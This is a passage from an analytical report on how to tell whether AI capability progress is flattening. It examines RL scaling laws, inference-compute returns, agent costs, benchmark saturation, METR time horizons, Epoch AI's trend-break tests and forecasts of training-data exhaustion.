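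A developer in the middle of that sequence would see a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and several research groups do use a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both laws fit the observed range almost perfectly, and the plateau appears only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Extrapolating to as much as twice the computation was highly reliable in mathematics and less steady in coding and planning. That is a short range for an early warning, because planners care about the next hundredfold increase, and the two laws may disagree completely there despite agreeing about the next doubling.

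If returns to RL were flattening, each tenfold increase would bring a smaller gain than the last, as with the gains of 9 and 4 above. But gains also shrink as a score approaches a test's maximum, regardless of how the model would do on harder problems. Shrinking gains are therefore evidence of flattening only if they also occur on tests where the model is still far from the maximum.

### The catch-up argument

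Progress can also slow without any change in the RL law, because the first reasoning models used so little RL. Suppose pretraining always uses 1 unit of computation, while RL starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold at each step. Suppose also that each step raises capability by 1 unit.

| RL computation | Total training computation | Increase in total from latest step | Gain per tenfold rise in total |
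|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 27 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 3.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 1.4 |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 1.0 |

The last column shows how much capability would rise if each step's rate of gain held until total computation had grown tenfold. It falls from 27 to about 1, although the returns to RL itself stay constant. The first step adds little to the total because pretraining accounts for most of it. The second adds almost as much computation as the whole pretraining run. After that, RL accounts for most of the total, and each further tenfold increase in RL comes closer to a tenfold increase in the total.

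In 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted when the rapid growth in RL computation would end. OpenAI had said it used ten times as much training computation for o3 as for o1, almost certainly counting only RL computation, and it released o3 four months after o1. Total computation for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. If RL computation kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the total within perhaps a year and would then have to grow at the slower rate. At fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

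The share of o1's training cost that went to RL was uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning, though both had also learned from reasoning written by other models. If o1 resembled DeepSeek-R1, there was much less room to scale up RL than the table suggests, because a single tenfold increase would raise the total training cost from 1.2 to 3 times the cost of pretraining.

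Ord's October 2025 forecast was more pessimistic. Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that RL for its Grok 4 already used as much computation as pretraining. Ord expected room for perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5, after which further increases would greatly raise the total cost of training. Since Ord also thought pretraining had stalled, longer reasoning would be the only form of scaling left.

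If the argument is right, the speed-up is a one-time effect. Suppose a capability index used to rise 10 points a year, and the RL catch-up adds 10 extra points over two years. The index rises 15 points a year during the catch-up and 10 a year afterwards. Someone who had taken 15 as the trend would report that progress had slowed by a third, when it had only returned to its earlier pace from a higher level.

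That slowdown has not appeared so far in 2026. The capability indices showed no break at the start of the year, and Anthropic's scores on its own index kept climbing into November. Ord's premise about pretraining has also failed, because OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord argued more generally that all these gains come from exponentially growing inputs and so cannot last forever, which is true but doesn't tell us when they will end.

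The catch-up argument may still have been right about RL. METR's hypothesis about why the trend in capability scores did not change in 2026 is true only if the gains from extra tokens slowed just as OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall. Epoch AI's arithmetic gives a reason to expect RL progress to slow around then, but it does not explain why pretraining revived at the same time. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because the companies do not publish how much computation they use for RL.

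The table also assumes that pretraining stays fixed, but developers can improve it too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint scaling law to both stages and uses it to compare 400 ways of splitting each budget between them. The best share for RL rises with the total budget. More pretraining data also makes the score climb faster as RL computation increases, and a lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score for the same amount of RL. If this carries over to frontier models, OpenAI's better base models should have raised the returns to its RL. Continued RL gains in 2026 would therefore not show that RL had escaped its limits, since the base models were also improving.

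### What longer reasoning buys

Outsiders can more easily study returns to inference compute, because anyone who can pay for a model can vary how much it thinks. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four AI agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 14 open-ended problems in algorithms, machine learning and chip programming. Each agent worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The researchers recorded the best solution so far at each point, compared these solutions in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

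The baseline is an agent with no memory, which starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best one. If one group holds n attempts and another holds m, all equally good on average, the best of all n + m attempts is in the first group with probability n/(n + m). These odds of n to m correspond to a lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m) points on the Elo scale. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always raises the agent's rating by 400 points.

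All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so they were learning something from their earlier work on the problem. At the largest budgets, every agent's gain fell below 400 in the combined results, and the user would do better to open a new session than to continue the old one. On a packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens across three sessions and scored 264 points higher than with one long session and 355 higher than with ten short ones. In one programming contest, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

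The 400-point line gives "flattening" an unusually precise meaning for agents, but a user can get around flattening within one session by starting others. A government should also not take a steady 400 points as proof that scaling is still worthwhile, because Elo ratings reflect which solution is better but not by how much. Near the best possible solution, more attempts can keep winning comparisons by tiny margins while the practical benefit disappears, so an analyst also needs the raw scores.

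Many published tests cannot show these gains because they allow models too few tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Evaluators typically allow 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the institute allowed 5 million. Scores on several benchmarks, including that one, kept rising well past the usual limits. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably.

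An official who followed scores at one small budget could therefore see progress flatten while the best attainable performance kept rising. The institute's tests also gave models feedback that few real users could provide. In half of the main runs and all the cybersecurity runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again, up to 999 times in the main runs.

The safer indicator is the gain between model generations at the same budget per answer, measured across a wide range of budgets. If a new model beats its predecessor at every budget, its developer has made real progress. If it wins only when it spends more, part of the improvement comes from the extra spending. If the two models perform equally at every budget, capability has flattened. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, and improved further when allowed to think longer.

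*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models also need less reasoning for the same problem. It compared five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose simple tasks whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. They generated 100 problems of each size, from 2 items to 500.

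For each model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. The researchers measured capability by the problem size over which this decline takes place. For addition, this size was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and about 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. Larger models' correct solutions were not systematically shorter, and larger models cost more to run per token, so the larger model would usually be the more expensive way to solve a problem that both can solve.

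Laber and colleagues see these results as a possible limit to naive scaling. The sublinear exponent is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because a constant exponent below 1 is a steady trend rather than a change in one. The experiment varied only model size, not the amount of RL or thinking time. It covered one family of small models and four toy tasks, and the largest model was built on a different base from the other four. The lack of shorter solutions is more useful for forecasting costs, though RL did not explicitly reward brevity, and a developer could add such a reward.

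### What a solved task costs

Even if capability keeps rising, a model that costs more than the people it replaces will have limited use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked how close AI agents were to that point, using METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR had charted how this horizon grows as the agent is allowed to spend more on each task, and Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

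At their cheapest points, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near their limits: GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full 1.5-hour horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending.

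These figures are probably too high. Ord notes that METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's models from those of o1, an expensive one. The spending on METR's chart is also a limit per task, and most attempts finish well below it. For example, an agent might need a $100 limit to reach a two-hour horizon because a few very long tasks use all of it, while a typical two-hour task costs $5. Ord's method would then give $50 an hour, when the typical price is $2.50. If the gap between limit and typical cost varies from model to model, the upward trend could also be an artefact. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the last increments of an agent's horizon are far more expensive than the rest.

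METR tried a more direct comparison with human labour in July 2026. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human given the same money would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR calculated that a further 1% improvement took around 16 hours of labour, or about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each entry.

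Six models then worked on the March 2026 version of the code, each spending up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the changes as fiddling with settings.

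The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. If 1% costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The two best models also swap places in the cheapest case, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. METR warns that its set-up was inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper set-up would lengthen the horizons much.

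As an indicator, the expenditure horizon is most useful for comparing generations of models under one fixed assumption. If progress were flattening, new models' returns would fall below human returns at about the same budget as old models' did. Instead, the horizon rose from zero to thousands of dollars between models less than a year apart, and stronger models have come out since. If agents improve enough, their returns will not fall below human returns at any budget, and the horizon will no longer exist. Officials would need to know that the series ending this way is a sign of success.

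### Whether falling prices make up for it

People usually answer worries about cost by saying that whatever is expensive this year will be cheap next year, and the evidence for this is good. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used benchmark price data from Epoch AI and the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI estimated roughly the same range in February 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

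Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, and by a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The gap between 40 and the newer 5 to 10 is weak evidence that the decline has slowed, because the older figures are prices per token and reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Epoch AI no longer considers the older figures ideal evidence, partly for that reason. A government tracking prices needs the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, measured the same way each year.

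A new ability may still be expensive when it first appears, but the rate at which prices fall determines how long it stays expensive. In an example from Epoch AI, an AI can at first do a complex piece of work only for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, it reaches $500 after two years. At fivefold a year, it takes almost three. Ord could therefore be right that practical use will trail the headline trend, even if the cost problem for any particular ability is temporary. The gap between practical use and the headline trend would widen if frontier costs rose faster than prices fell, and the warning sign would be a longer wait between the first expensive success and an affordable one.

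Part of the price decline comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and that part may slow. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size cannot be capable general agents, however they are trained. Models trained heavily by imitation also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price may be falling faster than the effective price for users with unusual tasks.

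## Benchmark scores and capability trends

Most people outside the AI companies follow progress through benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which a model earns a score. Nearly all scores have a maximum, and as models approach it, each new model gains fewer points than the last, even if its ability is growing as fast as ever. Researchers call this saturation, and at least two published claims that AI has hit a wall largely describe it.

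### How steady progress turns into shrinking gains

Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year. Suppose also that its score on some test follows the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−ability))

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year before | Right answers for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
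| 0 | 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 points | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 points | 7.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 points | 55 |

Ability grows at a steady rate in the table, yet the yearly gain in score falls from 23 points to 3. The ratio of right to wrong answers, in the last column, grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a real test, that line flattens near the top because some questions have wrong answer keys. If 3% of the keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 97%, and the ratio levels off at around 32.

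The opposite distortion occurs at the bottom of the range. A model whose ability rises from −4 to −3 gains only 3 percentage points, so scores on a very hard test can barely move for years and then rise sharply. Benchmarks can therefore falsely suggest an acceleration as well as a plateau.

### Two walls in multiple-choice exams

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes the claim that AI threatens human survival, partly by arguing that progress is getting more expensive. Its evidence is a chart of yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

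Steady progress in ability would have produced almost the same fall in yearly gains. If the best score was 42% at the end of 2020, roughly where OpenAI's GPT-3 stood, and ability then rose by 0.65 units every year, the logistic formula gives yearly gains of 16.1, 14.6, 10.9, 7.1 and 4.2 points. El Louadi's figure for the last year is 0.6 points lower, a difference that a handful of faulty questions could explain.

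The spending figures do not strengthen the argument, because they come largely from firms that track investment in companies, such as PitchBook and CB Insights, and few of those investors were paying for a higher MMLU score. A second chart in the paper has a line labelled as the observed loss, but El Louadi calculated it by applying the 2020 scaling law to the growth in training computation, so the line would be smooth whatever the models' actual losses were. The MMLU chart does show that the exam no longer distinguishes good models from better ones.

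*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, against training computation instead of time. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve anchored on two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 arithmetic operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90% at 10^25 operations, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across the board), and levels off near 95%. The gain per tenfold increase in computation is about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and under one point beyond 10^27.

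The ceiling is an assumption here, because an S-shaped curve needs at least a midpoint, a steepness and a ceiling, and data from two models cannot determine all three. Shukla took the steepness from an earlier scaling law and tried several other families of curve, but those have ceilings too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that logistic fits in general have the same problem. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences between data points can produce very different ceilings. Any curve for a percentage also has to flatten below 100.

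Events since then suggest that the curve may be right about MMLU-Pro and still be a poor guide to ability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, a range in which Shukla's curve leaves room for about five more points. Yet Anthropic's best released model gained 9.5 points on AECI between June and November. Better algorithms accounted for much of that gain, so Shukla's narrower claim that scale by itself adds few points on MMLU-Pro still holds. Shukla also remarks that "every graph that flattens signals the end of progress" just before somebody invents a new axis, which partly concedes that a flattening curve may not mean ability has stopped improving.

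### Putting many tests on one scale

When models exhaust a test, researchers write a harder one, but nobody can directly compare 98% on the old test with 50% on the new one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, links the two. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take an old test with a difficulty of 0 and a new one with a difficulty of 4, both with a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 3 gets 95% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Its successor, with an ability of 4, gets 98% and 50%. The old test shows a gain of 3 points and the new one 23, and both are consistent with one unit of progress. Nobody has to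 decide in advance how hard the new test is, since the models that took both tests reveal it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a 10-point rise means the same amount of progress anywhere on it. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly without a new test. A developer can train towards the benchmarks in the index, which would inflate its models' scores.

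METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling differently, by measuring difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times, fits a logistic curve to the success rate against task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the agent's horizon. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours.

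The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At that rate, horizons double about every three and a half months instead of every seven or eight. The post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of computing budgets, which is a version of the catch-up argument.

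### Testing for a change in the trend

Analysts can check whether a trend has really changed by using measures that do not saturate so easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) checked four of these for a change in trend: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

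Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Five could only speed up: a line whose slope grows slowly, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The other two were made of straight segments. One allowed a single change of slope, at whatever date fitted best, and the other had separate lines for models with and without reasoning training.

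Flexible curves tend to fit past data well whether or not they are right, so Epoch AI judged all eight by their forecasts. Using expanding-window validation, it fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, initially June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the predictions missed the results of the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping a single data point would change which curve forecast best.

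Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish which curve describes it. Epoch AI calls its method of ranking the curves approximate, not a formal statistical test.

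On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the scores better than a trend with a break. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted these constraints. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is not much for detecting a break.

Even so, if progress on WeirdML has been constant, it has also been fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, another forum post, converted the benchmark's scores into METR-style time horizons and found a doubling every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The same data also fit a jump followed by slower growth. The horizon more than tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-preview that September, then doubled about every six and a half months.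 The estimates are too uncertain to show which reading is right. If growth did slow after a jump, an official who had treated the months around the jump as the trend would have reported a slowdown throughout 2025.

Epoch AI designed its test to find acceleration, and it could easily have missed a slowdown. Only two of the test's eight curves, the segmented ones, could bend downwards, and none levels off. An analyst watching for flattening could use the same procedure but would have to add curves that level off.

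### Breaks that belong to one company

A chart of the best score at each date shows the rate of progress of whichever company is ahead. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI scores each sped up only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. An apparent change in the pace of AI may therefore be a change at one company that its competitors have already made or have yet to make.

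A stall at the leading company could mislead in the same way. Suppose company A leads with a score of 180 and stops improving, while company B stands at 170 and gains 15 points a year. The best score stays flat for eight months and then rises at B's pace. Someone tracking only the best score would report a plateau and a recovery, even though only A had stalled. The companies use similar methods and buy similar chips, so a general fall in returns to scaling should slow both at about the same time.

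Estimates of the trend also depend on which models are included. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could instead be explained by one jump, at the model Mythos, with no other change in pace. That explanation is hard to sustain when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders usually have only the released ones.

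### METR runs out of tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes the suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, that METR used until it added longer ones in November 2026. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the others.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of around 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

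A simplified calculation with two task lengths shows why the interval is so wide. If a model succeeds on 95% of two-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, the logistic curve through those points crosses 50% at about 27 hours. If the model instead succeeds on 92% of the two-hour tasks, the crossing moves to about 49 hours. A drop of three percentage points on the short tasks nearly doubles the estimate because the crossing lies far beyond both task lengths.

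In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that METR's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's time horizon as 16 hours or more. When a task suite saturates, the uncertainty intervals widen, and careless analysts can mistake the saturation for a plateau in capabilities. If every later model also appeared on a chart as "at least 16 hours", the line would be flat even if capabilities were still rising. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

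METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error, and they rise by 28–47% when the calculation counts failed human attempts. Whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

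Equal multiples of human time also do not mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range the steady relationship roughly holds. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows each as a tenfold gain. A model family improving at a constant rate would pass quickly through the easy range and then appear to slow down. Frontier models left that range some time ago, so the chart overstates their earlier progress relative to their recent progress.

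### Benchmarks that break

Flaws in tests of software skill can push scores up or down. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of repairing real programs, records that OpenAI stopped endorsing it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores, which can hide a real flattening. Faulty checks lower the highest possible score, so progress can appear to flatten when it hasn't. If a tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect model scores 90%, and its predecessors will seem to have stalled just below that.

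### Training on what a program can check

Reinforcement learning and benchmarking both work best where a program can verify the answer. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks to the suite, along with open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models continued to improve exponentially on checkable tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at grading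 philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while it rates models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a much stronger claim from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside each company with estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the converted estimate is 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

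The gap is evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as a description of office work, which METR also warns against. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because the 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the range METR trusted its suite to measure. Employees also give models jobs with vague instructions, and some of those jobs may be impossible, an objection Naam takes up. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a growth rate, but slow growth inside OpenAI would be a serious sign if it continued for a year or two.

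Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI. A test like this, on which scores can still rise a lot, is better for detecting flattening than any exam on which models already score 95%.

### The missing unit

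Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all these measures. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or stalling requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The table of yearly scores illustrates the point, since the same five models improve steadily in one column and barely improve in another.

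The choice of marking scheme can have as large an effect. GDP.pdf tests professional reading in ten fields, using 100 documents and 1,275 marking criteria, and gives a model credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If there is one task per document and a model meets each criterion independently, those scores correspond to meeting about 91.7% and 90.6% of the criteria. Scoring the same answers by the share of criteria met would therefore show a gain of about one point instead of five.

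Item response theory partly answers Lewis. It produces an interval scale only if the logistic formula describes how models actually succeed and fail, which nobody can check directly. Epoch AI could turn an accelerating ECI into a straight line, or a slowing one, by stretching some parts of the scale more than others. Agreement between measures built in different ways makes it less likely that a trend is an artefact of the scale, and this is the best reason to give weight to Epoch AI's three out of four.

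If new models stopped beating old ones on tests where higher scores were still possible, rankings alone would be enough to show that progress had halted. Any judgment that progress had only slowed, however, would always depend on the units chosen to measure it.

### What a real flattening would look like

If capability were flattening, progress would slow at the same time on several unsaturated tests, including some outside mathematics and code. Epoch AI already has a usable rule for "unsaturated": it calculates a score for a field only if a model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in it. The slowdown should also appear at more than one company, with the budget per answer held constant from one model to the next, and last for more than one generation of models. A slowdown on coding tests alone could mean that developers had changed what they train for. If the indices kept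 rising while scores on judgement tasks stalled, progress would have become narrower, and plans that depend on AI doing general office work would need revising first.

The readings available in early December 2026 show no such pattern. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scores 179.4 on AECI, two points more than Opus 5.5 did in September. On Artificial Analysis's separate index, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September, the same as Fable 5.1 and six points above its own predecessor. METR's November update shows models still improving exponentially on checkable tasks. Time horizons had been about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 hours for the early Mythos Preview in May. Newer models also did better than older ones on GDP.pdf and METR's evaluation-design task, which lie outside mathematics and code.

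The tests best suited to showing a flattening trend have the shortest histories. A break in trend takes time to detect even in a long series of scores, and judgement tasks do not yet have a long series. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

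## Supplies of data, chips and power

Developers need text, chips and electricity before they can train a model, so a shortage of any of these could signal slower progress well before a disappointing model appears. Outsiders can also estimate these supplies without a developer's cooperation, which they cannot do for training loss.

### Estimating how much text is left

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that AI developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the group, most of them at Epoch AI, moved the most likely date for using up all public human-written text to 2028.

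The forecast compares the amount of usable text with the amount that the largest training runs use. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Those central figures give 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

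Much of this text does little to improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss of performance. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, though it gains less each time, and they treated this as increasing the stock up to fivefold. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the work, gives the adjusted stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

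The group found that the training datasets of about 80 language models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the usable stock of 300 trillion. At that growth rate, the largest dataset would take about 3.9 years to match the stock, reaching it in 2028. The published forecast averages this trend with a second one derived from expected growth in computation, and its median is also 2028.

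Because the amount of text used for training grows exponentially, errors in the estimated stock have a fairly small effect on the date when developers run out. If three times as much usable text existed, they would exhaust it only 15 months later. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps together hold about two quadrillion tokens that search engines cannot reach. Using all of it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy.

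### Why the date moved

Epoch AI's summary gives 2024 as the original forecast date, although the 2022 announcement said "before 2026". Either way, two findings explain most of the change in the forecast. The 2022 estimate of about 10 trillion high-quality tokens assumed a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Others showed that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which enlarged it a further two to five times. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, the first finding delays the forecast date by 1.8 years and the second by 0.8 to 1.8 years.

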